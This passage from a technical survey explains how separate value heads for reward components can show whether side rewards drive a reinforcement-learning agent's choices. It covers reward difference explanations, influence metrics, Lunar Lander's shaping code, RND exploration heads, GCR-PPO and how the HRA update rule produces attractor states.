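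A positive Δᵢ favours a₁ and a negative one favours a₂. In the earlier choice between A and B, the RDX for B over A is −0.2 for the task and +0.3 for the side reward, which shows that the side reward decides the choice.

An RDX with many components can be hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX). They add up the sizes of all the negative differences to get the total disadvantage d. The positive part, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of components whose differences add up to more than d.

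The negative part, MSX⁻, shows why every component in MSX⁺ is needed. It is the smallest set of negative differences whose sizes add up to more than the sum of all the differences in MSX⁺ except the smallest.

Suppose a lander has the following differences between firing its main engine and doing nothing.

| Component | Difference in value |
|---|---|
| Low velocity | +5 |
| Closeness to pad | +4 |
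| Avoiding a crash | +1 |
| Upright angle | −6 |
| Main-engine fuel | −1 |

Firing is better by 3 in total. The disadvantage d is 7. Velocity alone doesn't outweigh it, but velocity and closeness together contribute 9, so they form MSX⁺. Removing the smaller of the two leaves v = 5. The angle's disadvantage of 6 is larger than that, so MSX⁻ contains only the angle. The short explanation is that firing slows the lander and brings it closer to the pad, which outweighs the effect on its angle.

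A component can appear in MSX⁺ even when the choice doesn't depend on it. If three components each favour an action by 5 and the total disadvantage is 7, MSX⁺ contains two of them. Removing any one of the three leaves a total advantage of 10, which still exceeds 7, so the choice stays the same. An MSX shows which components are enough to justify a choice, but the developer needs a separate calculation to find out whether removing one would change it.

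### Shaping rewards in Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues first checked the accuracy of their component values in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. The grid was simple enough for them to calculate the correct component values for the agent's current policy at each stage of training. Two of their methods learned values with almost no error. A method that trained each head as though its component were the only reward had errors that stayed large.

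They then studied Lunar Lander, where the agent can fire the main engine, the left engine or the right engine, or do nothing. They divided its reward into eight components:

| Group | Components |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Safe landing (+100), crash (−100) |
| Fuel | Main-engine cost, side-engine cost |
| Shaping | Stable angle, leg contact with the ground, closeness to the pad, penalty for high velocity |

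MacGlashan and colleagues later had nine components because they separated the left and right legs.

The two methods that had worked in Cliffworld also learned to land safely and consistently. But when Juozapaitis and colleagues examined the agents' choices, they found that the shaping rewards, rather than the outcome rewards, decided almost all of them. In one state near the pad, where the researchers expected avoiding a crash to matter most, the MSX for firing the main engine consisted mainly of velocity and closeness to the pad.

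This result is the most direct support for using component values to find a dominant side reward. A developer watching only the agent's success rate would have seen nothing unusual. These agents still landed, so a side reward can dominate individual choices without making the agent fail at the task. A single use of the engine may barely change the chance of landing. If it raises that chance by one percentage point and lowers the chance of crashing by the same amount, the two outcome rewards together make a difference of at most 2 points, which a shaping reward can easily exceed. Small effects on landing can still add up over hundreds of choices.

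The evidence comes from the researchers' inspection of selected states. They didn't report how often the shaping rewards determined the agent's choice, and they didn't train an agent without those rewards to see how its behaviour changed.

Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to the return whatever the agent does, so the component's value is the same for every action and its RDX is zero. In the potential-based version of collect-or-work, the side value is 10 for both collecting and working, so the RDX correctly shows that the side reward doesn't affect the choice, despite its large share. The differences in Lunar Lander therefore mean either that its shaping isn't exactly potential-based or that the heads were inaccurate.

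Inaccurate heads are a concern. In the method that trained each head separately, Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive values for components that could only give penalties, such as the one for high velocity. The optimiser produced small positive predictions early in training, and the algorithm amplified them by using them as targets for later predictions. MacGlashan and colleagues also saw the predicted value of crashing rise above zero in SAC-D. A single total can hide such errors, but they are easy to detect in separate heads when a component has a known sign.

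### Task and exploration heads

Many systems already train separate heads for reasons other than monitoring. Burda, Edwards and colleagues developed an early example, random network distillation (RND), for games with rare rewards (*Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, 2018). A fixed network with random parameters turns each observation into a set of numbers, and a second network is trained on the agent's past observations to predict those numbers. Its prediction error is usually large for unfamiliar observations, so the agent receives the error as an exploration bonus.

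Burda and colleagues used one value head for the game reward and another for the exploration bonus because they wanted to treat the two differently at the end of a game. The bonus return continued into the next game, so that losing didn't make the agent too cautious. The game return stopped, because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat. Separate heads also allowed different discount factors. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, raising the game reward's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance, but raising the bonus's as well made it worse.

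Two value heads didn't help by themselves. A single head performed slightly better when both returns ended with the game and had the same discount factor. Adding the RND bonus made a larger difference, raising the same algorithm's average final score from 2,497 to 8,152 on Montezuma's Revenge and from 0 to 1,859 on Venture. On Solaris, the score was slightly lower with the bonus, at 3,282 compared with 3,387.

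Separate heads also failed to stop a side reward from taking over when Burda and colleagues tested a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation. On Montezuma's Revenge, this two-headed agent scored only 400, well below the agent without a bonus. It moved back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated an action at random, so it was impossible to predict whether the agent would cross the boundary, and the agent kept receiving the bonus because the prediction error never disappeared. The researchers found this by studying the agent's behaviour, although a rising exploration value alongside a low task value could have been a warning sign.

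The researchers used the task head to judge when an RND agent had collected all the task reward it could reliably obtain. After that point, the agent often began playing with dangerous objects, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. This is less worrying than an agent abandoning task reward that is still available, but a low task value alone isn't enough to tell the two apart. It may mean that no reward is left or that the current policy won't collect it.

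RND's heads predict values for states only, so a developer can read how much task and exploration reward the agent is likely to collect from a state, but can't compare two actions there. A Q-value for each action could help with that comparison. Other systems based on PPO usually learn state values too, so they have the same limitation. RND also divides its bonus by a running estimate of how much the exploration return varies, so a change in the exploration head's predictions may partly reflect a change of scale.

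The RND version of *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator for training groups of agents, also calculates separate advantages for the task reward and the exploration bonus, then adds them. *TABX* describes how to check learned values by running the current policy 128 times from a chosen state and comparing the average return with the prediction. A developer whose simulator can restart from saved states could do this for every value head.

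### Component advantages for robots

In PPO, an advantage estimates how much better an action turned out than the critic expected from that state. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, calculate one advantage for each reward component. Their method, GCR-PPO, starts from the one-step error of each head:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

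A positive δᵢ means component i did better than its head predicted. The algorithm combines these errors over several steps into an advantage for each component. It then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of their sum. This preserves the advantages' relative sizes, which normalising each component separately would not do.

GCR-PPO calculates how the component advantages vary together across a batch. A developer could use the same numbers to find each component's share of the total variance, as with groups of language-model answers. This would show which rewards most influence the current update, although Munn and colleagues don't use it for monitoring.

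They use the separate advantages to protect the task. The designer labels each component as a task reward or a regulariser, meaning a side reward for things like efficiency and stability. The algorithm calculates a policy gradient for every component. If a regulariser's gradient g conflicts with a task gradient h, meaning that their inner product is negative, it replaces g with

g − (⟨g, h⟩ / ‖h‖²)h

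Suppose the task gradient is (1, 0) and the regulariser's is (−2, 1). Their sum is (−1, 1), which moves against the task. The formula changes the regulariser's gradient to (0, 1), so the sum becomes (1, 1). When two task rewards or two regularisers conflict, the method treats them symmetrically.

Munn and colleagues compared GCR-PPO with ordinary PPO on 13 standard robot tasks and two groups of custom tasks, in which a humanoid had to run or throw while meeting extra goals such as low energy use. They measured improvement as the difference between the two rewards divided by their average. GCR-PPO did better on 10 of the 13 standard tasks, with larger gains where the components conflicted more. The team also tested parts of the method separately:

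| Method | Standard tasks | Custom tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heads only | +2.1% | −12.04% | +0.21% |
| Heads and conflict removal, no priority for the task | +4.8% | −17.25% | +1.86% |
| Full GCR-PPO | +4.6% | +41.2% | +9.5% |

Separate heads alone made almost no difference overall. Most of the benefit on the custom tasks came from giving task rewards priority. Nearly all of it occurred in running, where the average improvement was 79.7%, compared with 2.6% in throwing. The scores measure total reward, including reward for the extra goals, so they don't directly measure how often GCR-PPO prevented a side reward from displacing the task.

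GCR-PPO increased training time by up to 54%, but more than 99% of the extra time went to resolving conflicts between gradients. As with SAC-D, a developer who only wants to read the heads can skip the part of the method that takes the most computation.

### Separate heads for image rewards

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) found a clearer benefit from separate heads. A diffusion model creates an image by removing noise over many steps, but the reward usually depends only on the finished image. The paper's critic predicts that reward from the noisy intermediate versions, which gives the model feedback on each step.

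They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on three equally weighted rewards. CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt, HPSv2.1 predicts how much people will like the image, and GenEval checks details such as whether the requested objects are present. One version of the critic had a head for each reward, and the other had a single shared head.

| Critic | CLIP | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
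| Separate heads | 0.2896 | 0.3441 | 0.4986 |
| Shared head | 0.2804 | 0.3138 | 0.4238 |

The separate heads improved all three scores, with the largest gain, about 18%, on GenEval. Liang and colleagues attribute this to differences in the rewards' scales and in the visual features they depend on. The comparison includes one score per reward for each critic and no measure of variation between training runs.

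Training on several rewards also slowed progress on individual ones. When GenEval was the only reward, the model scored 0.6392, but its images often had simplified compositions and missing backgrounds. Adding HPSv2.1 produced richer scenes and delayed these shortcuts, though they could still dominate with enough training. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend stopping training early. They demonstrate the shortcuts by comparing finished images and don't test whether the value heads could have revealed them sooner.

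## The case for measuring each component's effect on the agent's choices

Learned values predict how much of each reward an agent will collect, but a large prediction may not affect what the agent does. People who favour measuring influence ask what the agent would do if a component were removed. If it would act the same way, the component doesn't influence the agent's choices, however large its share of the predicted reward.

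A reward difference explanation answers this for two actions at a time. But a robot's action is often several continuous numbers, such as the torque at each joint, so there is no short list of alternatives to compare. Developers also want a number they can average over thousands of states and plot against training time. MacGlashan and colleagues designed their influence metric for these conditions. They note that RDX and MSX could also work in their setting, but find influence easier to use with continuous actions and easier to summarise.

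### From removing a component to measuring a slope

The derivation starts from an ideal that nobody can afford to compute. Let π*(s) be the action that the best policy takes in state s, and let π*₋ᵢ(s) be the action of the best policy for the same reward without component i. The optimal influence of component i is the distance between these two actions:

I*ᵢ(s) = ‖π*(s) − π*₋ᵢ(s)‖

To calculate each component's effect on the agent's choices, a developer would have to fully train one agent on the complete reward, plus one agent for each component with that component left out.

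MacGlashan and colleagues replace the extra agents with a single step of policy improvement. The component Q-values of the current policy add up to the total, so subtracting one of them gives the value of each action without that component:

Q₋ᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − wᵢQᵢ(s, a)

The influence is now the distance between the actions that maximize Q and Q₋ᵢ. This search version needs no retraining, but finding the best of infinitely many actions takes a lot of computation. It is also sensitive to noise, because a small error can move the maximum from one peak to another that is almost as high.

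Algorithms like SAC don't jump to the best action anyway. They move the policy a little way uphill. Let ā be the action that the policy currently prefers and λ a small step size. The gradient ∇Q(s, ā) points in the direction in which Q rises fastest as the action changes, and its length is the steepness of the rise. One step leads to ā + λ∇Q(s, ā), or without component i to ā + λ∇Q₋ᵢ(s, ā). Subtracting one from the other removes ā and leaves the influence metric:

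Iᵢ(s) = λ‖∇Q(s, ā) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(s, ā)‖

Since Q and Q₋ᵢ differ only by wᵢQᵢ, the formula simplifies to

Iᵢ(s) = λ|wᵢ| ‖∇Qᵢ(s, ā)‖

This slope version multiplies the component's weight by how steeply its value changes around the chosen action. It requires one gradient from each value head. To compare components, MacGlashan and colleagues divide each one's influence by the sum for all components, which cancels λ, and call the result fractional influence.

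Discrete actions have no slope, so for them the paper suggests measuring how much the agent's action probabilities change when a component is removed, though it doesn't develop the idea.

### Three components and one action

MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate the metric with three components and a two-dimensional action. Component 3 contributes a large value, but its influence is low because that value is nearly the same for every action. Component 2 has high influence because without it the policy would move toward the peak of component 1. Component 1 has low influence because component 2 outweighs it.

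A version with a single number a as the action makes the calculation easy to follow. All weights are 1.

| Component | Value of action a | Best action without it | Shift in best action | Slope at a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 10 − (a − 1)² | 0 | 0.2 | +1.6 |
| Side reward | 10 − 4a² | 1 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Constant | 50 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The total value is highest at a = 0.2. The constant component supplies 72% of the value there but has no influence by either method. Removing the side reward moves the best action by 0.8, and removing the task reward moves it by 0.2, so the search version gives the side reward four times as much influence as the task reward.

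The slope version gives the task and side rewards equal influence at the top of a smooth peak, because the total slope there is zero and their slopes must cancel. With any number of components, each component's gradient there is equal and opposite to the sum of the others, so its length can't exceed the sum of their lengths, and its fractional influence can't exceed one half.

Slopes can differ more while the policy is still moving toward a peak, or when the best action is at the motors' limit. In the published illustration, the agent's action is only near the best one, so the slopes for components 1 and 2 can differ somewhat. But a developer who waits for a side reward to reach, say, 80% of the influence may never see this in a settled agent. Running the search version on a small set of saved states would avoid this problem with a tolerable amount of computation.

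The slope version has even more trouble when a side reward has taken over completely. Suppose the agent's habits mean it will earn no task reward whatever it does next. The task value is then zero for every action. If the side value is 10 − 4a², the agent chooses a = 0, where both slopes are zero. The fractional influence is zero divided by zero, and with a trained network the result would depend on the network's errors. Measuring slopes at several actions around the chosen one would help, because at a = 0.1 the side value's slope is −0.8 while the task value's is still zero.

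### Potential-based shaping as a test with a known answer

The potential-based rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell provide a case where the true influence is exactly zero. Over an episode of n steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The discounted shaping rewards sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) because the intermediate potentials cancel. If the terminal state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The Q-value of the shaping component is therefore −Φ(s) for every action and under every policy. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the corresponding result for the best policy's total Q-value, which shaping lowers by Φ(s) for every action.

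Such a component can still have a large share, as in the potential-based version of collect-or-work. A developer could use the component to check the value heads, since any influence they attribute to it must be an error.

An undiscounted log is misleading for potential-based shaping. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the potential is 10 throughout a 1,000-step episode until the terminal state, where it is 0. Each of the first 999 steps gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1, and the last gives −10. The logged shaping return is −109.9, but the discounted shaping return from the start is −10. An otherwise identical 100-step episode would have a logged return of −19.9 and the same discounted return. The shaping therefore has no effect on whether the agent prefers long episodes, although the log makes it look like a penalty that grows with episode length.

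The potential must be zero when an episode ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that shaping subtracts at each step the potential it added on the step before. If the episode ends in a state with nonzero potential, no later step subtracts it, and the leftover amount can change which policy is best. They apply the same condition to episodes cut off after a fixed number of steps.

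Some designers break the condition on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task that rewards only reaching a goal. With a terminal potential of zero, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, so an agent gets no lasting credit for coming close. The paper's method keeps non-zero terminal potentials to speed up learning, but this removes the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, if potentials depend on the action as well as the state, the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses an action, or its best policy may change.

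A component with zero influence can still affect how an agent learns. Müller and Kudenko point out that fixed potential-based shaping is equivalent to adding the potential to the agent's initial Q-values and training on the original reward. They tested an agent on a 25-by-25 grid, using the best policy's values as the potential, which is about the most helpful guidance a designer could give. The agent quickly learned to reach the goal when all Q-values started at 0, but it hadn't converged after 100,000 training steps when they all started at 1 or at −1. The exact influence of the shaping was zero in every case, so measuring it couldn't show whether the shaping was helping.

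Exact potential-based rewards are also uncommon in some fields. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which studied a humanoid robot learning to run, observes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping rewards, which aren't guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Developers of those systems have to measure the influence of shaping because they can't assume it is zero.

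### Lunar Lander's shaping in the source code

Juozapaitis and colleagues found that shaping rewards decided most of the lander's choices, which could not happen if the shaping were exactly potential-based and the heads accurate. *lunar_lander.py*, the program that defines the environment, shows that the shaping isn't exactly potential-based. It calculates a potential from the lander's state as follows, in the program's own units:

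Φ = −100 × distance from the pad − 100 × speed − 100 × tilt + 10 for each leg on the ground

At each step the shaping reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The discount factor is missing from the first term. MacGlashan and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.99, and for such an agent the reward splits into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is potential-based and doesn't affect the best policy if the final potential is zero. The remainder adds 1% of the new potential to the reward at every step, which penalizes the agent for being far from the pad, moving fast or tilting. The lander starts at a distance of about 1.41, so the initial penalty for distance alone is about 1.41 points per step. The penalty for running the main engine at full power is 0.3. The missing discount therefore creates an incentive several times larger than the fuel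 penalty at the start of the descent.

The end of the episode also differs. The Farama Foundation's current documentation, *Lunar Lander*, confirms that on the last step the program replaces the usual reward with +100 for coming to rest or −100 for crashing or leaving the screen, so it never subtracts the last potential. With both differences, the discounted value of the shaping is −Φ(s) plus a weighted average of the later potentials. Actions change those later potentials, so the shaping can influence the agent's choices even if every head is perfect.

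These shaping rewards contain part of the intended task. Farama Foundation specifies that the lander counts as having come to rest "whether or not it is on the landing pad", so the reward of 100 is the same either way, and only the shaping for position makes the pad a better place to land. Suppose two landers come to rest upright at the same height, one at the centre of the pad and the other at a horizontal distance of 0.5 from it. Without discounting, the second lander's shaping return is 50 points lower. If the designer wants the spacecraft on the pad, the position component should have a lot of influence, even though it is called a side reward.

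### What the Lunar Lander agents relied on

MacGlashan and colleagues recorded the average fractional influence of every component across ten training runs of a million steps each. The landing reward had little influence on the agents' decisions at the start of training. The crash penalty had a lot of influence at first and less later, which the researchers interpreted as the agents learning to avoid crashes first. The shaping components for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence to the end, while several other components never had much influence.

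The researchers call the shaping result a sign of "possible overreliance on shaping rewards". It agrees with what Juozapaitis and colleagues found using a different algorithm and discrete actions, and it covers whole training runs instead of a few selected states. But the agents eventually learned good policies, so the side reward did not keep them from learning the task. A developer who treated its large influence as a reason to end training would have stopped agents that were going to succeed.

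The missing discount and the landing rule suggest a less worrying explanation for some of that influence, since the agents were responding to incentives in the full reward. An experiment with the discount restored and the final potential removed could separate guidance from incentive. Exact shaping would have no true influence, so any influence still measured would come from errors in the heads. MacGlashan and colleagues didn't run this experiment or train agents without the shaping components, so they couldn't establish whether the agents relied too much on those components.

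There is another reason to doubt that the landing reward has low influence. After touchdown, the simulator delays the reward for many steps while the agent's observations stay the same, so the landing head could not predict how soon the reward would come. MacGlashan and colleagues added an observation that measures how long the lander has been motionless, then trained new value models with and without it on 2,000 recorded episodes. Over the last 25 steps of successful landings, adding the observation reduced the typical error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation between predicted and actual returns from 0.521 to 0.996.

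An error of this kind can carry over into the slopes used to calculate influence. Its effect on influence is uncertain, because a head can be wrong about the level of a value and right about how the value changes with the action, or the reverse. The researchers compared each head's predictions with actual returns, which checks only the level.

### The falling penalty in Bipedal Walker

The version of Bipedal Walker with obstacles comes closer to the failure that developers want to detect. MacGlashan and colleagues found that early in training, when the penalty for falling could leave agents standing still, this penalty had more influence than the reward for forward progress. Both the predicted value of forward progress and the return from it were close to zero, so the agents were not moving forward and predicted little reward from doing so. The researchers concluded that the penalty was holding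 back exploration. As the agents improved, the reward for forward progress became more influential than the penalty.

The researchers tested this conclusion by changing the weight of the penalty. The weight stayed at 1 for one group of agents and rose from 0.01 to 1 during training for the other. Each group had ten runs, and the researchers measured forward progress in all evaluation episodes from the first 200,000 training steps. The agents with the rising weight made significantly more forward progress and learned faster. In these agents, the reward for moving forward had the most influence from early in training.

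The improvement in forward progress is good evidence for the diagnosis. The change in influence adds little, because influence is proportional to weight, so cutting the penalty's weight to a hundredth reduces its influence even if the agent behaves as before. The researchers also did not lower the weight of another component, such as the one for head movement, for comparison, to check that the penalty they had identified was the right one to change.

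It is unclear how quickly the schedule raises the weight. MacGlashan and colleagues say the weight comes close to 1 after a million training steps, but their formula, tanh(0.0004 × (t − 100)) after the first 100 steps, exceeds 0.99 by about step 6,700. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose between the two, and a much shorter period of low weight might not have the same benefit.

The agents with a constant weight also learned good policies in the end, so the experiment shows that influence can help explain slow learning. It doesn't show whether the metric could have distinguished these agents from ones that would have stood still forever, because early in training both kinds of agent might have had a dominant penalty and no expectation of forward progress.

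The crash penalty in Lunar Lander was also influential early and declined later, but the researchers saw this as ordinary learning and left the weight alone. The walker's penalty was suspicious because it was influential while the forward return stayed near zero. A developer therefore needs the component returns and values alongside the influence to judge whether a strong penalty is hindering learning.

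For most of one episode with a trained walker, forward progress influenced the agent's choices more than the falling penalty did, but the penalty had more influence at two points. The first was harmless, as the agent was about to fall into a pit, and forward progress again had more influence once the agent had steadied itself. The second was troubling. The agent had become unable to move forward, and MacGlashan and colleagues inferred that it preferred standing to falling. They suggest that if the obstacle was passable, the agent may have needed more exploration. An average over the episode would not have distinguished these two moments, so it is worth plotting influence at each step when an agent gets stuck.

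### Components that work together

Removing components one at a time can miss a group of side rewards that jointly control a choice. In the earlier choice between A and B, the task value was 10 for A and 9.8 for B, and a side reward added 0.3 to B. Suppose a second side reward also adds 0.3 to B, raising its total to 10.4. The agent chooses B, and it still does if either side reward is removed, because B is then worth 10.1. Each side reward therefore seems to have no effect on the choice, but removing both makes the agent choose A.

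The slope version still detects such components to some extent, because each has its own slope, but it divides the influence among them. A designer who splits one side reward into four equal parts will see four small influences instead of one large one, even though the agent behaves the same way. The same problem arises in Lunar Lander, where position, angle and velocity are separate components of what is arguably a single reward for a controlled approach.

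A developer can calculate the side rewards' combined influence by summing their weighted gradients and then measuring the length of the sum. Adding up their separate influences would overstate it when side rewards oppose each other. If two side rewards have weighted slopes of +5 and −5, their separate influences add up to 10, but together they don't move the agent.

The metric also omits direction, so a side reward that pushes the agent toward the task can have the same influence as one that pushes it away. The inner product of the task gradient and the side gradient recovers the direction. It is positive when a small change in the action that follows one gradient would increase both rewards, and negative when the rewards conflict. Munn and colleagues apply the same test to the gradients that update a robot's policy, but a developer could apply it to actions purely for monitoring.

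### Distant actions and missing Q-functions

The slope version measures only the effect of small changes in the action, but the alternative that matters may be very different from the current one. In Lunar Lander, for example, the main engine stays off whenever its control is below 0 and starts at half power above 0, according to *lunar_lander.py*. The side engines stay off while their control is between −0.5 and 0.5. If the agent's preferred setting for the main engine is −0.5, a small change to it doesn't affect the spacecraft, so the true slope of every component with respect to that control is zero, even if firing the engine would prevent a crash.

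A trained network smooths over such steps, so its slopes won't be exactly zero, but they may reflect the smoothing more than the engine. The search version is better here because it also considers settings that fire the engine. For a choice between a few separate options, an RDX is simpler and shows how large the advantage is.

The units of the action also affect the slopes. If one component depends mainly on steering and another on the throttle, measuring the throttle from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 makes the second component's slope a hundred times smaller. Fractional influences are comparable only if the developer has put all parts of the action on sensible scales.

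Finally, measuring influence requires a Q-function for each component, which GRPO and most PPO systems lack. A developer could train separate component Q-functions for monitoring, but MacGlashan and colleagues caution that when an algorithm improves its policy using actual returns, the link between learned component values and the agent's decisions is weaker. In SAC-D, the actor follows the gradients of the same Q-functions that the developer uses to measure influence. With a separate monitoring network, the measured influence could be highest for the task reward even while the returns used to update the policy favour a side reward.

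## Whose behaviour do the separate values describe?

A component's value depends on which policy will choose the agent's later actions. Three training methods assume different policies, although their update rules differ in only one term. Under one of these methods, the task head can output a high value for an agent that never does the task.

### Three update rules

All three methods use the update target introduced earlier, rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′), but with different next actions a′.

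| Method | Next action a′ | Policy that the values describe |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) | The one with the highest Qᵢ(s′, a′), chosen separately for each head | A different policy for each component, serving that component alone |
| Q-decomposition with Sarsa | The one the agent actually takes | The joint policy, including exploration |
| Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) | The one with the highest total, Σⱼ wⱼQⱼ(s′, a′) | The joint policy without exploration |

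The oldest version, which uses Sarsa, comes from *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003). It builds an agent from subagents that each have their own reward and learning process. Each subagent sends its Q-values to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest sum. If the subagents learn with Sarsa, which updates values using the action taken next, the whole agent reaches an optimal policy. If they learn with Q-learning, which uses the best next action according to each subagent's own values, the result is suboptimal. A subagent's Q-learning values are right only if that subagent will choose all the later actions, but the arbitrator chooses them. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) credits Russell and Zimdars with the term "illusion of control" for this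 error.

Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted drQ from an algorithm for teams of agents. Like Q-learning, drQ updates its values using the best next action, but it chooses that action by total value, so every head uses the same one. SAC-D, the method of MacGlashan and colleagues, samples the next action from the current joint policy. Its heads, like Sarsa's values, therefore describe an agent that still acts partly at random.

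### Why HRA trains its heads separately

In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (HRA), van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) knowingly used the rule that Russell and Zimdars had found to be suboptimal. They wanted faster learning in environments where the total value is too complicated for a network to learn well. Suppose an agent has to collect several fruits. Under the joint policy, the value of one fruit depends on where all the others are, because they affect the agent's route. If the agent wanted only that fruit, its value would depend only on the distance to it, which is much easier to learn. They accepted a "semi-consistent" training target, meaning one that leads to a good policy but not the best one.

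Their first test used a 10-by-10 grid with ten possible fruit locations, five of which held a fruit in each episode. The agent received a reward of 1 per fruit, and the episode ended after the fifth fruit or after 300 steps. HRA had one head per location. It clearly outperformed DQN, a standard algorithm that learns only the total value, even though both used the same network. When the researchers limited each head's input to the agent's position and the fruit at that head's location, HRA improved further, while DQN did worse with the restricted network.

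HRA performed best in this test when it used the average next value over all actions instead of the highest. The heads then estimate values for an agent that moves at random forever. Since they all evaluate the same policy, their values add up to the random agent's total. The real agent instead picks the action with the highest total. Van Seijen and colleagues were surprised by how well this worked in navigation tasks. One likely reason is that even a random walker tends to reach a fruit sooner if it starts closer.

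They also used random-policy values in Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The agent learned nearly 1,800 separate value functions, each for reaching one location, and weighted each one by the worth of whatever object was there.

| Player | Score from a fixed start | Score from random starts |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
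| Best earlier algorithm | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with object positions | 2,423 | 589 |

Van Seijen and colleagues trained A3C, another standard algorithm, on object positions like those they gave HRA. A3C learned from 800 million frames of play, compared with about 150 million for HRA. The positions alone therefore don't explain HRA's lead, although HRA also used knowledge about locations and objects that A3C lacked. The evidence that HRA learns quickly is strong.

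In the same experiments, Van Seijen and colleagues added a reward of −1,000 for touching a ghost. When the agent added up the values from its heads, its score rose to about 10,000 and then began to fall. They studied its games and found that it had trouble finishing levels because the ghost values outweighed the pellet values once only a few pellets remained. A pellet was worth 10, so a rise of one percentage point in the discounted probability of touching a ghost cancelled the value of a pellet. The heads also predicted collisions for a player moving at random, who would hit ghosts far more often than the real agent. The researchers solved the problem by rescaling the combined score values to between 0 and 1 and reducing the ghost weight from −1,000 to −10.

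### Collect-or-work under each rule

In the collect-or-work example with r = 0.4, working is worth 9.025 and collecting forever is worth 8, so the agent should work. HRA's task head values working at 9.025. It values collecting at 0.95 × 9.025, or 8.574, because the agent could still go to work on the next step. The side head values collecting at 8, which is correct only if the agent never works. Each prediction is right for an agent that maximizes only that component, but no agent can earn both amounts.

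HRA adds them anyway and values collecting at 16.574. The agent collects, faces the same choice again and keeps collecting forever. The task head still supplies 52% of the predicted value, although the true task return is zero. An RDX computed from these heads would also be misleading, because it would show collecting ahead by 8 on the side reward and behind by only 0.451 on the task. That 0.451 is the loss from starting work one step late. Under the policy the agent actually follows, it never starts work, so choosing to collect gives up the full 9.025.

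HRA makes this mistake whenever 20r exceeds the 0.451 lost by waiting one step, which happens once r passes about 0.023. The agent should give up the task only when r exceeds 0.451, a threshold twenty times higher. At r = 0.03, the agent gives up a task worth 9.025 for side rewards worth 0.6, while the task head supplies 93% of the predicted value. The side reward is dominant here because of the training method, not the designer's reward.

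The next table shows the settled values of collecting at r = 0.4 for each method. The Sarsa agent picks one of its two actions at random on 10% of its steps. Working is worth 9.025 in every row, because the agent has no further choices in the corridor.

| Method | Task value | Side value | Total | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 8.574 | 8.000 | 16.574 | Collect |
| HRA with random-policy heads | 8.165 | 0.762 | 8.927 | Work |
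| Sarsa | 8.551 | 0.420 | 8.971 | Work |
| drQ | 8.574 | 0.400 | 8.974 | Work |

Random-policy heads lead to the right choice at every r in this example, because working and collecting become equally good at the same r for a random agent as for the best one. But their values can still describe the wrong agent. At r = 0.5, where the best policy is to collect forever, these heads give collecting a task value of 8.165 and a side value of 0.952, so the task's share is 90% even though the agent never works.

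### Attractors

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, traced HRA's error to the order of two operations. A correct target adds up the heads and then finds the best action. HRA finds the best action for each head and then adds up the results. With positive weights, the second procedure never gives a lower value:

Σᵢ wᵢ maxₐ Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ maxₐ Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s, a)

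The two sides are equal if a single action is best for every head. When the heads favour different actions, HRA overestimates the state's value. Laroche and colleagues define a state as an attractor if the overestimate is large enough that

maxₐ Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s, a) < γ Σᵢ wᵢ maxₐ Qᵢ(s, a)

The left side is the value of the best available action, and the right side is the value HRA would give to waiting one step without reward. In an attractor, an HRA agent that can wait will wait at that step and at every later one.

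The starting point in collect-or-work doesn't quite meet this definition. The left side is 16.574 and the right side is 0.95 × 17.025, or 16.174, because collecting gives a reward of 0.4. The starting point becomes an attractor if the side reward is in a room behind another one-way door, so that the agent can enter the corridor for a value of 9.025, enter the room for a value of 8, or wait. HRA assigns waiting a value of 16.174, so the agent waits forever. The heads' values, 8.574 for the task and 7.6 for the side reward, look balanced, but the agent collects neither reward.

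Laroche and colleagues say that adding randomness to the agent's choices doesn't solve this, because the agent isn't stuck between equally good actions. An agent can also keep moving among a set of attractor states without ever reaching a goal.

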